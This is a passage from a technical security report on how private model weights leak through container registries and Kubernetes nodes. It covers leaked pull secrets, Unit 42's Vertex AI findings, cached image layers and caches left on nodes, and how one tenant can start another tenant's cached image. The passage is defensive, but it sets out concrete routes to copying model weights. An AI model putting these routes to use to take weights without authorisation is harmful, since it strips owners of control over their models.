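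The researchers also wanted fine-tuned language models, for which Google had disabled the export button. Fine-tuning on Vertex AI produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The adapters were in storage buckets in the tenant project, not in images, and the same service account could read those buckets. The researchers copied the files and matched the numbers in the folder names to models in the customer's project.

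The buckets also contained the files of the conventional machine-learning models. Unit 42 describes obtaining the images first and the models from the buckets afterwards, so it is unclear whether the images contained any weights. ModeLeak is therefore better evidence about pull permissions than about weights in images. If the images did contain weights, permission to pull them would have been enough to take the models.

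*ModeLeak* also describes a flaw in custom training jobs. Anyone with permission to create such a job could run code under a different Google-managed account, which could read and write all the project's storage buckets and read its database tables. A startup script on the machine revealed the addresses of internal Google image repositories. The researchers downloaded images from those repositories that their original account could not access, but they could not determine how much else was exposed.

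Read-only access is enough to steal weights, although administrators often treat a read-only role as safe because its holder can't break anything. The prediction account would have done little harm if it could have read only its own deployment's repository and bucket. Unit 42 recommends checking every model before deployment, letting very few people deploy to projects with sensitive models, and keeping test projects separate from production. Separating projects seems the most dependable measure, because it limits the loss even when a check misses a malicious model.

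#### Google's private images

In March 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* reported a similar problem in Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs AI agents. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service. The credentials belonged to a Google-managed account that, by default, could read every storage bucket in the customer's project.

The same account could read Google's private image repositories. Google refused access when the researchers tried an ordinary customer account. With the first account, they downloaded images of the software that runs agents and listed other restricted images they had not known about. The downloaded images exposed Google's proprietary code, but Unit 42 does not report finding model weights in them. A customer's weights would have been at greater risk in the storage buckets.

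Google responded by documenting these accounts more fully and recommending that customers replace the default account with one that has only the permissions their agent needs. It also changed the deployment process, so the researchers' original code may no longer work. Google told Unit 42 that the account could not alter production images, so an attacker could not have used it to plant code in other customers' agents.

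Two months earlier, *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) had described other ways for users with few permissions to take over Google-managed accounts in Agent Engine and Ray on Vertex AI. So broad default permissions remained a problem in parts of the platform after Google fixed the flaws in ModeLeak. In both of Unit 42's studies, only the researchers are known to have used the access.

### How often registry logins leak

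The most direct count of leaked pull secrets comes from Aqua Security's *The Ticking Supply Chain Attack Bomb of Exposed Kubernetes Secrets* (November 2023). Aqua's researchers searched public code on GitHub for Kubernetes secrets that hold registry logins and got more than 8,000 initial results. They narrowed these to 438 records with a username and password, of which 203 (46%) still worked. Most of the working logins allowed pushing as well as pulling, and most of the registries contained private images.

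The affected organisations included two large blockchain companies and several Fortune 500 companies, according to The Hacker News' *Kubernetes Secrets* (2023). Base64 encoding may have contributed to these leaks, because it makes a password look unreadable to a developer about to publish the file. The study covered one website at one time, so it shows that working registry logins leak, but not what share of them do.

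Newer surveys are larger but count secrets of every kind. Flare found more than 10,000 Docker Hub images that leaked secrets in one month, many of them in personal or contractors' accounts that company monitoring did not cover. Techzine reports that about a quarter of the developers removed the secret from the image within two days.

In 2026, Pagani and Ivanov listed by type all 199 credentials they had confirmed, and none was a dedicated registry login. The list includes 29 GitHub tokens and five AWS keys, which can give access to GitHub's and AWS's registries if they have the right permissions. The researchers could test only some types of credential, so registry logins may still be leaking.

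Attackers use stolen registry logins. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks so far* (2026) describes how an attacker logged in to Docker Hub on April 22, 2026, with valid credentials belonging to the security company Checkmarx. The attacker pushed malicious images of KICS, Checkmarx's code scanner, and moved five existing tags to them. Attackers had done much the same to Trivy, another security scanner, in the preceding weeks.

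In both cases the attackers used the logins to distribute malicious software. Someone who used a stolen login only to download a private model would be harder to notice, because the tags and images in the registry would not change.

### Remedies and their costs

Registries commonly grant permissions by repository, so a company that keeps ten models in one repository usually can't give a server access to just one of them. If each model has its own repository and login, a stolen login exposes one model's 14 GB of weights instead of all 140 GB. The company then has to maintain ten sets of permissions and keep a copy of each login in every namespace that uses it. As ModeLeak demonstrated, separate repositories don't provide this protection if one account can read them all.

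Nodes have no reason to push images, so their logins can be limited to pulling with almost no drawback. A thief who steals a pull-only login can still download the model, but can't repeat the KICS attack by replacing the model server with a version that sends out the weights. The build system does need a login that can push, so the team has to protect that one separately. If pod definitions identify images by digest, an attacker who moves a tag can't change what the nodes run.

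Short-lived logins can interrupt the service if renewal fails. Alauda's *Add ImagePullSecrets to ServiceAccount*, documentation for one Kubernetes product, describes a token that lasts about an hour by default and tells users to replace the pull secret before it expires. If nobody does, pods already running continue, but new nodes can't pull the image, so the service can't expand when demand rises. A credential provider renews logins automatically, but it requires a plugin on every node and depends on the service that issues the tokens.

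A company can also configure the registry to accept connections only from its own network. An outsider who finds a password on GitHub then can't use it, even if it never expires. Developers at home, outside build services and customers also lose access unless the company sets up a private connection for them. This restriction would not stop an attack like ModeLeak, in which the attacker's program was already running inside the cloud. Limiting outbound traffic from the serving machines would help there, because the attacker still has to move the weights out.

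Download logs may show which model a thief took and with which login, though they don't prevent the theft. They are much more informative if each cluster has its own login. If all nodes, developers and build machines use the same account, an investigator can tell them apart in the log only by network address, which several machines often share.

### Which pulls would look abnormal

A new node legitimately downloads the whole model, so an alarm based on download volume would go off whenever the cluster expanded. The team can instead compare the registry's log with the cluster's own records of nodes and pods. If the cluster adds ten nodes and starts the model on each, the log should contain ten downloads of the weights layer, one from each node, shortly after Kubernetes assigned the pods. The team would need to explain an eleventh download, even though it adds only a tenth to the traffic.

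| Pull | Why it stands out | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| From outside the cluster, its caches and the build machines | No server there needs the model | A developer testing the image |
| By a node with no pod that uses the model | The kubelet normally pulls an image for a particular pod | A job that loads images in advance |
| Of the same layer, twice by one node | The node should already have it | Cleanup of a full disk, or a failed first attempt |
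| Of a retired model | No current pod definition names it | A return to an earlier release |
| Of a layer, without a request for its manifest | A runtime normally needs the manifest to find the layer | A client resuming an interrupted download |
| Of many different models by one account | A model server normally needs one | Replication, or a new cluster |

The last pattern fits ModeLeak best, because one prediction server had no reason to download the images of every other deployment. The requests carried a valid token, so a check for failed logins would have found nothing.

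These checks require a log of individual layer requests, with the account, address and digest for each. A log of manifest requests alone would not show a download by someone who already knows the layer's digest and requests it directly. If nodes pull through a cache, the team also needs the cache's log.

If a thief takes the weights from a node after a legitimate pull, any sign of the theft would have to come from the node or its outbound traffic, not from the registry's log.

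## What stays on a node after the model stops running

When Kubernetes deletes a pod, it also deletes the pod's temporary storage, but the image stays on the node. Kubernetes (2024) describes images as a read-only area that running containers don't modify, so the weights are still on the disk, unchanged since the node pulled the image. They remain until the kubelet or an administrator removes the image, and some copies can remain afterward.

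### The two forms of an image in containerd

Containerd can leave two copies of each layer on the disk. The compressed copy is in a directory called the content store, and the unpacked files are called a snapshot. A container needs only the unpacked files. The compressed copy is useful for later pushing the image from this machine or passing it to another node.

In *The Lazy Pod That Lies*, Kliukovkin (2026) measured the compressed and uncompressed sizes of Mistral-7B, a public model whose weights take up 14.48 GB. Gzip reduced them by 21.9%, to about 11.3 GB, a larger saving than the "negligible" one Docker describes. A node that keeps both forms therefore uses about 25.8 GB for this model. An image built with zstd at the build tool's default level was no smaller than the original, so both forms would take up about 29 GB.

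The setting `discard_unpacked_layers` controls whether the compressed layers stay. containerd's *CRI Plugin Config Guide* gives its default as `false`, which keeps them. If an administrator changes it to `true`, containerd's garbage collection can delete each compressed layer after unpacking it:

```
[plugins.'io.containerd.cri.v1.images']
  discard_unpacked_layers = true
```

Since version 2.1, containerd has normally pulled images through a newer component that doesn't support this option. When the option is on, containerd goes back to its older method and logs a warning. The warning doesn't mean the setting has failed.

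midbai's *如何减少容器镜像占用的磁盘空间*, a Chinese-language guide to saving disk space with containerd 1.7.15, warns that the option affects only images pulled after the change. Compressed weights from earlier pulls stay where they are. The guide also notes that a node without the compressed layers can't export or push the image, so a team that deletes a model from its registry by mistake can't restore it from such a node.

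Many Kubernetes products choose this setting for the customer. Spegel, a tool that lets nodes pull layers from one another, works only where nodes keep the compressed layers, so Spegel's *Compatibility* covers several of these products. CoreWeave, which rents out GPU clusters, configures them in advance to meet Spegel's requirements. GitLab's engineering ticket *Find solution for "failed to get reader from content store" error* mentions that Google's managed Kubernetes service discards the compressed layers by default.

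| System, with default settings | Compressed layers after unpacking | Space for Mistral-7B with gzip |
|---|---|---|
| containerd on its own | Kept | 25.8 GB |
| Docker Engine 29 or later, new installation | Kept | 25.8 GB |
| Azure's managed Kubernetes (AKS) and Minikube | Kept | 25.8 GB |
| CoreWeave's GPU clusters | Kept | 25.8 GB |
| Amazon's managed Kubernetes (EKS), kind and Talos | Discarded | 14.5 GB |
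| Google's managed Kubernetes (GKE) | Discarded | 14.5 GB |

These defaults probably explain why two sources seem to conflict. Docker writes that containerd needs more space than Docker's older storage system because it stores images both compressed and uncompressed. In Kliukovkin's start-time tests, however, the image store grew by the size of the artifact, to within 5%, at both 14 and 140 GB. The random test data couldn't be compressed, so keeping both forms would have doubled the growth. Kliukovkin ran the tests on kind, a tool that creates small Kubernetes clusters for testing. Spegel lists kind among the systems that discard compressed layers. Kliukovkin doesn't report the setting, but kind's default would produce this result.

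On machines that serve models without Kubernetes, Docker keeps its older storage system after an upgrade from an earlier version until an administrator switches to the new one. The older system holds only unpacked files. After the switch, the old images disappear from Docker's lists but remain on the disk. Docker also warns that containerd has its own storage directory. If a company has moved Docker's data to a separate, better-protected disk, new images still go to containerd's default location until someone moves that directory too.

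Spegel could also let a new node get a model's layers from an old node after a team has deleted the model from the registry. Sidero Labs, which develops the Talos operating system for Kubernetes nodes, explains that with Spegel installed, containerd looks for an image on its own node first, then on other nodes, and only then in the registry.

### When the kubelet removes an image

The kubelet checks for unused images every five minutes, according to Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection*, but by default it deletes them only when disk use is high. According to AWS's *How do I configure Amazon EKS worker nodes to clean up the image cache*, deletion starts by default when disk use reaches 85% and continues until it falls to 80%. The kubelet starts with the images that have gone unused the longest.

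Suppose a GPU node has a 2 TB disk that is 40% full (800 GB), and the team has just retired Mistral-7B. The kubelet starts cleaning when disk use reaches 1,700 GB, so if use stays around 40%, it never removes the model. If the team adds a new model of the same size every week and the node keeps both the packed and unpacked forms of each, the disk takes about 35 weeks to reach the limit. If the node keeps only the unpacked form, it takes more than a year.

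Even then, the kubelet stops after freeing 100 GB, which is about four such models in both forms. A model retired the previous week would probably remain on the node after the first cleaning.

AWS shows how to lower the limits to 70% and 60%. On this disk, cleaning would then start at 1,400 GB, which is 600 GB more than is now in use. A limit below 40% would remove the retired model, but it would also keep deleting every other unused image, including those the next pod may need.

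The kubelet doesn't remove an image while any container made from it exists, even a stopped one. A finished job that nobody has deleted from the cluster can therefore keep its model on the node.

#### An age limit for unused images

An administrator can also tell the kubelet to remove images after a certain time without use, however empty the disk is. Kubernetes' *KEP-4210* (2023), the design document for this option, sets the default to zero, which turns it off. The option has been stable since version 1.35. A one-week limit takes one line in the kubelet's configuration:

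```
imageMaximumGCAge: 168h
```

With a one-week limit on unused images, if the last pod using a model ends on a Monday, the kubelet should remove the image the following Monday, up to five minutes late. But the kubelet loses its record of image use when it restarts. If it restarts on Saturday, the week starts over and the image stays until the next Saturday, 12 days after the pod ended. If the kubelet restarts every six days, the limit never takes effect.

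Kubelet restarts are part of ordinary maintenance. AWS's instructions for changing the disk limits on an existing node include one, and rebooting the machine also restarts the kubelet. The age limit therefore needs to be shorter than the usual time between restarts. The kubelet counts images removed because of age separately from those removed for lack of space. If the age count stays at zero on a node with old images, the limit probably isn't working.

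A short limit also causes more downloads. KEP-4210 gives the example of a job that runs once a week, whose image the node has to pull every time if the limit is less than a week. The limit applies to all images on a node, so a team could put its private models on a separate group of nodes with a limit of, say, one day, without changing the limit on the other nodes.

Kubernetes developers added the age limit to save disk space, and it isn't a precise tool for removing secrets. A working group considered a policy of keeping no images at all and decided that an age limit was enough. But the design document warns that a very low limit might make the kubelet delete an image right after pulling it. It also calls removal "best effort", because the kubelet can only ask the container runtime to delete an image.

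### Caches left behind by lazy pulling

With lazy pulling, a container starts before its image has finished downloading, and the node fetches files from the registry as the program reads them. The snapshotter, which manages the unpacked files, keeps the fetched data in its own cache. Removing the image doesn't always empty every cache that holds its data.

Kliukovkin found this by accident while testing two lazy-pulling systems, AWS's SOCI and the open-source eStargz. Each timed run had to begin with no model data on the node, so Kliukovkin removed the image with `crictl rmi --prune`, a standard command for deleting unused images, emptied the snapshotter's cache directories and cleared the file data held in memory. To check whether the node had started empty, Kliukovkin also counted the bytes it received over the network during the run. An empty node would have to receive at least the full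 size of the image.

Some SOCI runs failed this check, so part of the model must already have been on the node. Kliukovkin traced the leftover data to containerd's content store and a separate SOCI cache of downloaded layers. Both were outside the directories that the test had emptied, and the removal command had left both in place. Kliukovkin excluded the affected results from the paper. With both caches controlled, a start with a 14 GB model transferred about 15.8 GB.

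An operator who wasn't measuring network traffic would have had little reason to suspect anything, because the model would have started normally and perhaps a little faster. The finding comes from one version of SOCI on a small test cluster, and Kliukovkin doesn't report whether containerd would have cleared its own store later. Still, it shows that a successful removal command doesn't prove the weights are gone.

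With lazy pulling, how much of the model stays on a node depends on the system. SOCI fetches nearly the whole image in the background while the container starts, so the node gets a full copy even if the program never reads the weights. eStargz fetches almost nothing until the program reads a file, so a node that started a container but never loaded the model may have very little of it. Once a server has read all the weights, as most language model servers do, the cache contains the complete model in pieces.

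#### A cache with no size limit

Kliukovkin read the source code of the eStargz snapshotter, version 0.18.2, and found no setting that limits the cache's size. The only built-in way to reclaim space is to remove an image. Operators often put such caches on a separate volume, and the kubelet doesn't count the space used there. In the tests, Kubernetes reported no shortage of disk space even when the cache was full. The kubelet's 85% rule therefore won't clear old weights from a separate cache volume. An age limit should still work, since it doesn't depend on disk use.

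Old weights in the cache can also break models that are still running. Kliukovkin had a pod read every file of a 140 GB model through a 92 GB cache. Because the model was too big for the cache, 188 of its 280 files were unreadable even when the cache began almost empty. When data from other images already filled 95% of the cache, 264 files were unreadable. Companies therefore have a good reason to clear retired models from these caches even if they aren't worried about theft.

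The effect on a running pod depends on how the cached data is cleared. In one trial, Kliukovkin deleted other images' cached data while the damaged pod was running, and an unreadable file became readable again. Restarting the snapshotter, however, made every later read fail for as long as the pod existed, although Kubernetes still listed the pod as running.

Ordinary image tools can miss data in these caches. Docker warns that `docker save`, which exports an image to a file, can produce an incomplete archive without reporting an error if the image was pulled lazily. With eStargz, the missing weights may be in the snapshotter's cache on the same disk, so their absence from the archive doesn't show that they are gone from the machine.

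Google's managed Kubernetes has a form of lazy pulling called image streaming. *Reducing image pull latency on Kubernetes*, from Ray, an open-source project for running programs across many machines, explains that once image streaming has cached an image, later pulls on any cluster benefit. This suggests that Google keeps a copy outside the node, so cleaning up the node's disk wouldn't affect it.

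### Preloaded disks, machine images and snapshots

An operator can skip the pull by giving each new node a disk that already contains the container image. Google calls this a secondary boot disk. Google Cloud's *Use secondary boot disks to preload data or container images* describes a tool that starts a temporary machine, pulls the container images onto a disk, and saves the disk's contents as a disk image, a template for making disks. The tool then deletes everything it created except the template. Google makes a separate disk from the template for each node and deletes it with the node.

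When ten nodes have a preloaded model, each has a copy on its secondary disk, and the template contains one more. Shutting down the cluster removes the ten copies on the nodes' disks, but the template stays in the company's Google Cloud project until someone deletes it.

Google Cloud's *GKE Disk Image Builder* explains that the tool stores unpacked files, so the weights in the template are ready to read, and that it can pull from private registries with a service account's token. The registry's log would then show one download of the weights, by the tool, however many nodes later run the model. Comparing that log with the cluster's list of pods, as suggested earlier, would not reveal these copies.

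The template also has its own access permission. A company can let another project create disks from it by granting that project's accounts the Compute Image User role. Cancelling a person's registry login does not affect this role. Anyone who can create a disk from the template and attach it to a machine they control can read the weights.

Google doesn't support changing the secondary disk of an existing node. To remove a retired model, the team has to build a new template, create a new group of nodes that uses it, and delete the old group. If the team deletes the model from the registry but keeps the old group, Google still puts the retired weights on every node the group adds when demand rises.

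*Data loading best practices for AI/ML inference on GKE* (Kaufman and Ram, 2024), written by two Google product managers, recommends putting only the server software on the secondary boot disk. The weights can go on a Hyperdisk ML disk, which up to 2,500 nodes can share. For that many nodes, separate preloaded disks would hold about 36 TB of copies of Mistral-7B, compared with 14.5 GB on one shared disk. To change the model, the team loads a new disk and redeploys its pods, then has to delete the old disk.

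Other cloud providers have similar features. AWS, for example, suggests starting nodes from a disk snapshot, which has the same effect as Google's template. Copies can also be made by accident. If a company backs up its nodes' system disks every night, each backup includes the image store, and the kubelet can't delete anything from a backup. An engineer can also copy a model unintentionally by setting up one node, testing the model on it and saving that node as the machine image for the rest. Preparing machine images on a computer that has never pulled a private model avoids this.

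### Who can read the files on a node

A node's administrator can read any unpacked model on the node's disk with ordinary file commands, without a registry login and whether or not a pod is using the model. Whether Kubernetes lets another pod start from the cached image depends on how the kubelet checks credentials.

An administrator can use `kubectl node-shell` to open a shell on a chosen node from their own computer, without a password for the node. CoreWeave's instructions for checking containerd's settings use this command. Anyone with enough permissions in the cluster to run it can also copy files from the image store.

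Privileged pods have much the same access. Spegel, a typical example, runs one pod on every node and, according to Sidero Labs, needs privileged access because it works directly with the container runtime and the node's files. Monitoring and storage tools often run in a similar way. An attacker who takes over one of these tools could collect every model stored on the nodes where it runs, including models the company stopped using months ago.

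Google's method for preloading plain data rather than container images gives pods more limited access to the disk. A pod mounts a directory on the node through a `hostPath` volume, and any other pod on that node that is allowed to use `hostPath` can mount the same directory. A cluster can restrict this access by allowing `hostPath` volumes only in selected namespaces.

An ordinary container can't normally see the node's image store. To read it, an attacker who breaks into a model server would need a container escape, a flaw that lets a program get out of its container and act on the node. With administrator rights on the node, the attacker could read the retired models as well as the one being served. A single break-in can therefore expose more models if the image store is older. It may expose twelve on a node that has served a new version every month for a year, compared with one on a node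 that keeps only its current model.

#### The containerd permission flaw

For years, containerd also gave its own directory overly loose permissions. GitLab's *CVE-2024-25621* (2025) explains that containerd created `/var/lib/containerd` with the permission code 711 instead of 700. Code 700 lets only the owner, normally the administrator, enter the directory, while 711 also lets any other user account on the machine pass through it without being able to list its contents. Local users may therefore have been able to reach the content store, where containerd keeps the compressed layers.

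A user could have read a layer only if they knew its exact path and the permissions further down allowed it. Anyone with the manifest could work out the path, because it contains the layer's digest, which the manifest lists. The advisory doesn't mention the unpacked files, so such a user may have found little on a node that had discarded its compressed layers.

A second directory also had loose permissions that could potentially let local users read the contents of Kubernetes' local volumes. Model servers that download their weights from object storage commonly put the weights in such a volume, so keeping them out of the image would not necessarily have protected them.

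The flaw mattered most on shared machines, such as a research group's GPU server. Few people other than administrators have accounts on a typical Kubernetes node, and a program in an ordinary container can't reach the directory.

NVD's *CVE-2024-25621 Detail* (2025) lists fixes in containerd 1.7.29, 2.0.7, 2.1.5 and 2.2.0. GitLab's entry lists only versions before 1.7.29 as affected, so an administrator who relied on it could wrongly conclude that version 2.1.4 was safe. An administrator who can't upgrade can correct the permissions by hand. This command shows the current code, which should be 700:

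```
stat -c %a /var/lib/containerd
```

Correct permissions protect the files only while the node's operating system enforces them. Someone who later gets the drive may be able to recover deleted weights from it unless it was encrypted or securely erased.

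## Whether one workload can use an image another workload pulled

An ordinary container can't open the node's image store, but its owner may still get the weights by asking the kubelet to start a container from the stored image. For years the kubelet didn't check whether the owner was allowed to use the image. Since Kubernetes 1.35 it checks by default, but it exempts images that were already on the node and still accepts logins that have since stopped working.

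### Two tenants on one node

Suppose a company serves models to several customers from one cluster and gives each customer, or tenant, its own namespace. Tenant A starts a pod from a private image, and the kubelet pulls the 14 GB weights layer with A's pull secret. Tenant B has no login for that repository, but creates a pod with these lines:

```
image: registry.example/models/chat:v1
imagePullPolicy: IfNotPresent
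```

If B's pod runs on the same node, an older kubelet finds the image there, skips the pull and starts the container. B's login is never checked, because only the registry would check it and the kubelet doesn't contact the registry. The Kubernetes project gave a similar example in 2025 when it announced a fix for the problem, which had been in its issue tracker for more than ten years.

The kubelet originally handled the three pull policies as follows:

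| Pull policy | If the node has the image | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| `IfNotPresent` | Starts the container without contacting the registry | Pulls the image |
| `Always` | Checks with the registry, then downloads any missing layers | Pulls the image |
| `Never` | Starts the container without contacting the registry | Fails |

If the pod's definition doesn't set a pull policy, Kubernetes uses `Always` for an image with the tag `latest` or no tag, and `IfNotPresent` for an image with any other tag or a digest. Teams that identify their images precisely, as security guides recommend, therefore get `IfNotPresent`, which skips the registry if the node already has the image.

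To use the image, B has to know its name, have permission to create pods in some namespace, and get a pod onto a node that has the image. The name may be easy to guess, because version tags are short and predictable. On an older kubelet, B can test guesses with the `Never` pull policy. The pod starts only if the image is on the node, and neither outcome appears in the registry's log. B can also request a particular node in the pod's definition, unless the cluster's rules forbid it.

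Once the container can start, B can use it to copy the weights file to B's own storage. Some server images lack ordinary file tools, in which case B can mount A's image as an image volume in a container that has them.

Changing workload A's own pods can't stop workload B from using an image that A pulled. A pull policy applies only to the pod that contains it, so if A chooses `Always`, the kubelet checks A's login more often, but B can still use the image.

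### Forcing a registry check at every start

The older remedy is AlwaysPullImages, an admission controller (a part of the API server that can change or reject objects as users create them). It sets the image pull policy of every new pod to `Always`, so B can't choose a different one.

Kubernetes' *KEP-2535* (2021), the design document for the newer check, explains why this uses little bandwidth. If the node already has the layers, the runtime requests only the manifest, which is a few kilobytes, instead of downloading the 14 GB again. A private registry checks the login before sending the manifest.

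The drawback is that the registry must be reachable whenever a container starts. If a model server crashes while the registry is down, the kubelet can't restart it until the registry is back, even though the node has all the weights. The kubelet waits longer after each failed attempt, up to five minutes, so the model can stay offline for a few minutes after the registry recovers. An operator also can't add pods during the outage, even on nodes that already have the model.

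Kubernetes still recommends AlwaysPullImages for clusters that have several tenants or a few private images that need stricter control than the rest. *Kubernetes 1.35* (Jiménez Cerrada and Grasso, 2025), a guide for the security company Sysdig, calls the `Always` workaround "neither intuitive nor watertight". The guide doesn't describe how to bypass it, but an operator who relies on each team to set the pull policy has no protection against a tenant who chooses another one.

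### How the newer check works

With KEP-2535, the kubelet remembers which logins have successfully pulled each image, and contacts the registry only about logins it doesn't recognise. For tenants A and B, the check works like this:

1. A's pod requests the image, which is not yet on the node. Before pulling it, the kubelet writes a record of intent, a small file that names the image.
2. The runtime pulls the image with A's login.
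3. The kubelet writes a record of the successful pull, then deletes the record of intent.
4. B's pod requests the same image. The kubelet compares B's credentials with the record and finds no match.
5. The kubelet tries to pull the image with whatever credentials B has. The registry refuses, so B's container doesn't start.

If B had its own valid login, the registry would send the manifest in step 5. The kubelet would then add B's login to the record and start the container from the layers already on the disk. Under the `Never` policy, the kubelet can't contact the registry, so B's container fails after step 4.

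The record of a pull is a readable text file in the kubelet's directory. Shortened, and with invented values, A's looks like this:

```
{"credentialMapping": {
  "registry.example/models/chat": {
    "kubernetesSecretCoordinates": [{
      "namespace": "tenant-a",
      "name": "registry-login",
      "uid": "7c1e...",
      "credentialHash": "a94f..."}]}}}
```

Kubernetes gives each object a unique identifier, the UID, when it is created. The hash lets the kubelet recognise the login without storing the password. A later pod passes the check if either the hash or the Secret matches, and the kubelet then starts it without contacting the registry. If a company copies one login into five namespaces, the hashes are the same, so only the first pull on each node has to contact the registry.

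The record of intent is needed if the kubelet crashes during step 2. The runtime may finish downloading the image while the kubelet is down, and without the record the image would look preloaded. When the kubelet restarts and finds a record of intent for an image that is now on disk, it creates a pull record with no accepted logins, so the next pod to request the image must pass a registry check. The kubelet also checks with the registry if it can't read a record.

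Kubernetes' sources conflict on what happens when someone changes the password in a Secret. The 2025 announcement and the design document state that the kubelet accepts the new password for the cached image because it comes from the same Secret, but the *Images* documentation page states that a rotated credential requires a new pull. If the announcement and design document are right, a Secret that once contained a working login still gives access to the cached image even if its current password is wrong. An operator can test this on one node with a harmless private image.

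### The four verification policies

An administrator chooses which images the kubelet checks with one line in its configuration, for example:

```
imagePullCredentialsVerificationPolicy: AlwaysVerify
```

| Verification policy | Images the kubelet pulled | Preloaded images |
|---|---|---|
| `NeverVerify` | Not checked | Not checked |
| `NeverVerifyPreloadedImages` (default) | Checked | Not checked |
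| `NeverVerifyAllowlistedImages` | Checked | Checked, except those on a list |
| `AlwaysVerify` | Checked | Checked |

Each entry in the third policy's list can match a single image name, everything under a path such as `registry.example/public/*`, or a whole registry. Entries can't include tags, so an administrator can't exempt one version of a model and check the others.

The feature was in alpha and off by default in Kubernetes 1.33 (2025). It has been in beta since 1.35, with the default policy active unless an administrator changes it. *Kubernetes 1.37* (Jimenez Cerrada, 2026) lists no change to it among that version's security features. *Kubernetes Security* (Bisi, 2026) reports that it was still in beta on December 4, 2026, and that developers were working on updates for version 1.38, due on December 16.

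An upgrade can stop pods that used to work. Jiménez Cerrada and Grasso advise administrators to check beforehand that every pod has credentials for its images, since some may have been relying unnoticed on another pod's pull. They also expect more requests to the registry. A team that watches its registry log for theft should expect manifest requests with no layer downloads after them. Refused requests from a node that already has the image deserve attention, because a workload without valid credentials would produce them if it tried to use an image another workload had pulled.

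### Images and logins that escape the check

The default exemption for preloaded images covers some of the fastest ways to deliver a large model. If a node starts from a disk snapshot that already contains the image, or a script pulls the image directly through containerd, the kubelet normally has no record of a pull. Any pod on that node can then use the weights, as in older versions. `AlwaysVerify` removes this exemption, but the first pod to use each login then needs access to the registry, even though the node already has the model.

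Images can also become exempt by accident. The Kubernetes project warns that when the kubelet first runs with the feature on, it counts every image already on the node as preloaded. A private model that a node pulled under version 1.34 therefore stays available to other tenants after an upgrade to 1.35, possibly for as long as the node exists if its disk never fills up. The project advises removing such images before turning the feature on. Replacing the nodes during the upgrade has the same effect, unless the new ones start from a disk that contains the old images.

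Deleting the directory of pull records makes all cached images count as preloaded after the next kubelet restart. Images pulled while the feature is off are exempt from the checks. `NeverVerify` is therefore a better way to postpone the checks, because the kubelet continues to write records and can use them to enforce the checks later.

If the nodes pull images with a shared login, no verification policy separates tenants, because the login works for any pod. The kubelet marks an image pulled with that login as available to every pod on the node. To keep tenants apart, the company has to give each tenant its own login and revoke the shared login's access to the private models.

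The check also applies only to requests that go through the kubelet, so it doesn't stop a privileged pod from reading the node's disk.

### A customer whose registry access ends

Suppose a customer's contract for the chat model ends and the provider cancels the customer's registry login. The customer still uses other services on the cluster, so it keeps its namespace and can create pods. Three of the cluster's ten nodes still have the chat model's image, which they pulled with that login.

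On the other seven nodes, a new pod fails because the registry rejects the login. On those three, the kubelet finds the login in its records and starts the pod without contacting the registry. The customer can keep running the model by directing its pods to those nodes.

Bisi says KEP-2535 prevents the use of a cached image after access is revoked, but the design document contradicts this. It treats any login that once pulled an image as permanently valid for the cached copy, and recommends the `Always` pull policy to anyone worried about expiry. It also leaves out periodic checks, though it says they could help confirm that a customer still has a licence. In 2025, Kubernetes listed support for expiring credentials as future work.

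The records survive kubelet restarts and reboots, and disappear only after the kubelet removes the image. The customer can prevent its removal indefinitely by leaving a pod that uses it on the node, since the kubelet keeps any image that still has a container.

Deleting the customer's pull secret may not help either. If the customer knows the username and password, it can create a new Secret with the same contents, and the hash will match. The provider has to use one of these measures:

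- Turn on AlwaysPullImages. The registry then refuses the cancelled login at the next start, but a container that is already running continues.
- Delete the customer's pods that use the model, then remove the image from the three nodes.
- If the cluster pulls images with service-account tokens, cancel the account's permission at the registry, then delete the account and create it again. Kubernetes explains that the kubelet records the account's UID, which changes even if the name stays the same. A new pod then needs a fresh check, which the registry refuses.

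The third measure, service-account pulls, doesn't require contacting the registry every time another tenant's workload restarts. Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending October 04, 2026* (2026) reports that these pulls should become stable in version 1.38, but that they don't support lazy image streaming and can fail if they take longer than the credential lasts. A one-hour credential could be too short for a 140 GB model, which took Kliukovkin about 76 minutes to start from a slow disk.

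None of these measures recovers weights the customer copied while its login worked. A vendor such as Cohere can't use these measures for private deployments, where the customer controls the kubelet.

### Settings for single-tenant fleets and shared clusters

The choice depends on whether everyone who can create pods may also have the weights, and on how much disruption a registry outage would cause. The table shows whether a new container starts on a node that already has the model.

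| Request | Default policy | `AlwaysVerify` | AlwaysPullImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a tenant who never had a login | Only if the image is preloaded | No | No |
| From a former customer whose login pulled the image there | Yes | Yes | No |
| From an authorised pod during a registry outage | Yes, if the image is preloaded or the login has worked there before | Only if the login has worked there before | No |

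The default policy with `IfNotPresent` suits a fleet that serves one company's models, where only people allowed to have the weights can create pods. Pods that share a login cause almost no extra registry requests, and the model can restart during a registry outage. Preloaded nodes can also start it without the registry. Forcing `Always` on this fleet would let a registry outage stop pods from starting, and it wouldn't keep the weights from anyone.

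A cluster shared by several customers needs at least `AlwaysVerify` and separate logins. If customers can lose access to a model but stay on the cluster, `AlwaysPullImages` is safer, and the provider should run the registry with as much redundancy as the model servers. For the most valuable models, the provider can also give each tenant its own nodes and enforce that assignment. This leaves some GPUs idle when a tenant has little work, but one tenant's pod never reaches a disk with another tenant's weights, and a container escape exposes only the models of the tenant whose container was attacked.

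## Retiring a model: finding and removing every copy

The weights stay on the node's disk even when the kubelet won't start a pod from the cached image. To retire a model completely, the operator has to delete them from every node, registry and build machine, in an order that prevents one system from copying them back to another. The *Application Container Security Guide* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tells organisations to decide how they will destroy images and what data they must extract first, and to include the storage behind their containers in disposal plans. The guide, which NIST (2017) announced in final form that September, leaves the procedure to each organisation.

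### How many copies there are to remove

Suppose a company serves a private model the size of Mistral-7B. Its image is in three regional registries and one mirror (a pull-through cache), two build machines still have the weights in their caches, and 200 nodes have run the model. By Kliukovkin's measurements, the weights take up 14.48 GB as plain files and about 11.3 GB as a gzip layer. For the table, we assume that the registries and the mirror store only the compressed layer, that the build caches store only unpacked files, and that each node pulled the image once.

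| Place | Copies if nodes keep only unpacked files | Size | Copies if nodes keep both forms | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three registries | 3 | 34 GB | 3 | 34 GB |
| One mirror | 1 | 11 GB | 1 | 11 GB |
| Two build caches | 2 | 29 GB | 2 | 29 GB |
| 200 nodes | 200 | 2,896 GB | 400 | 5,158 GB |
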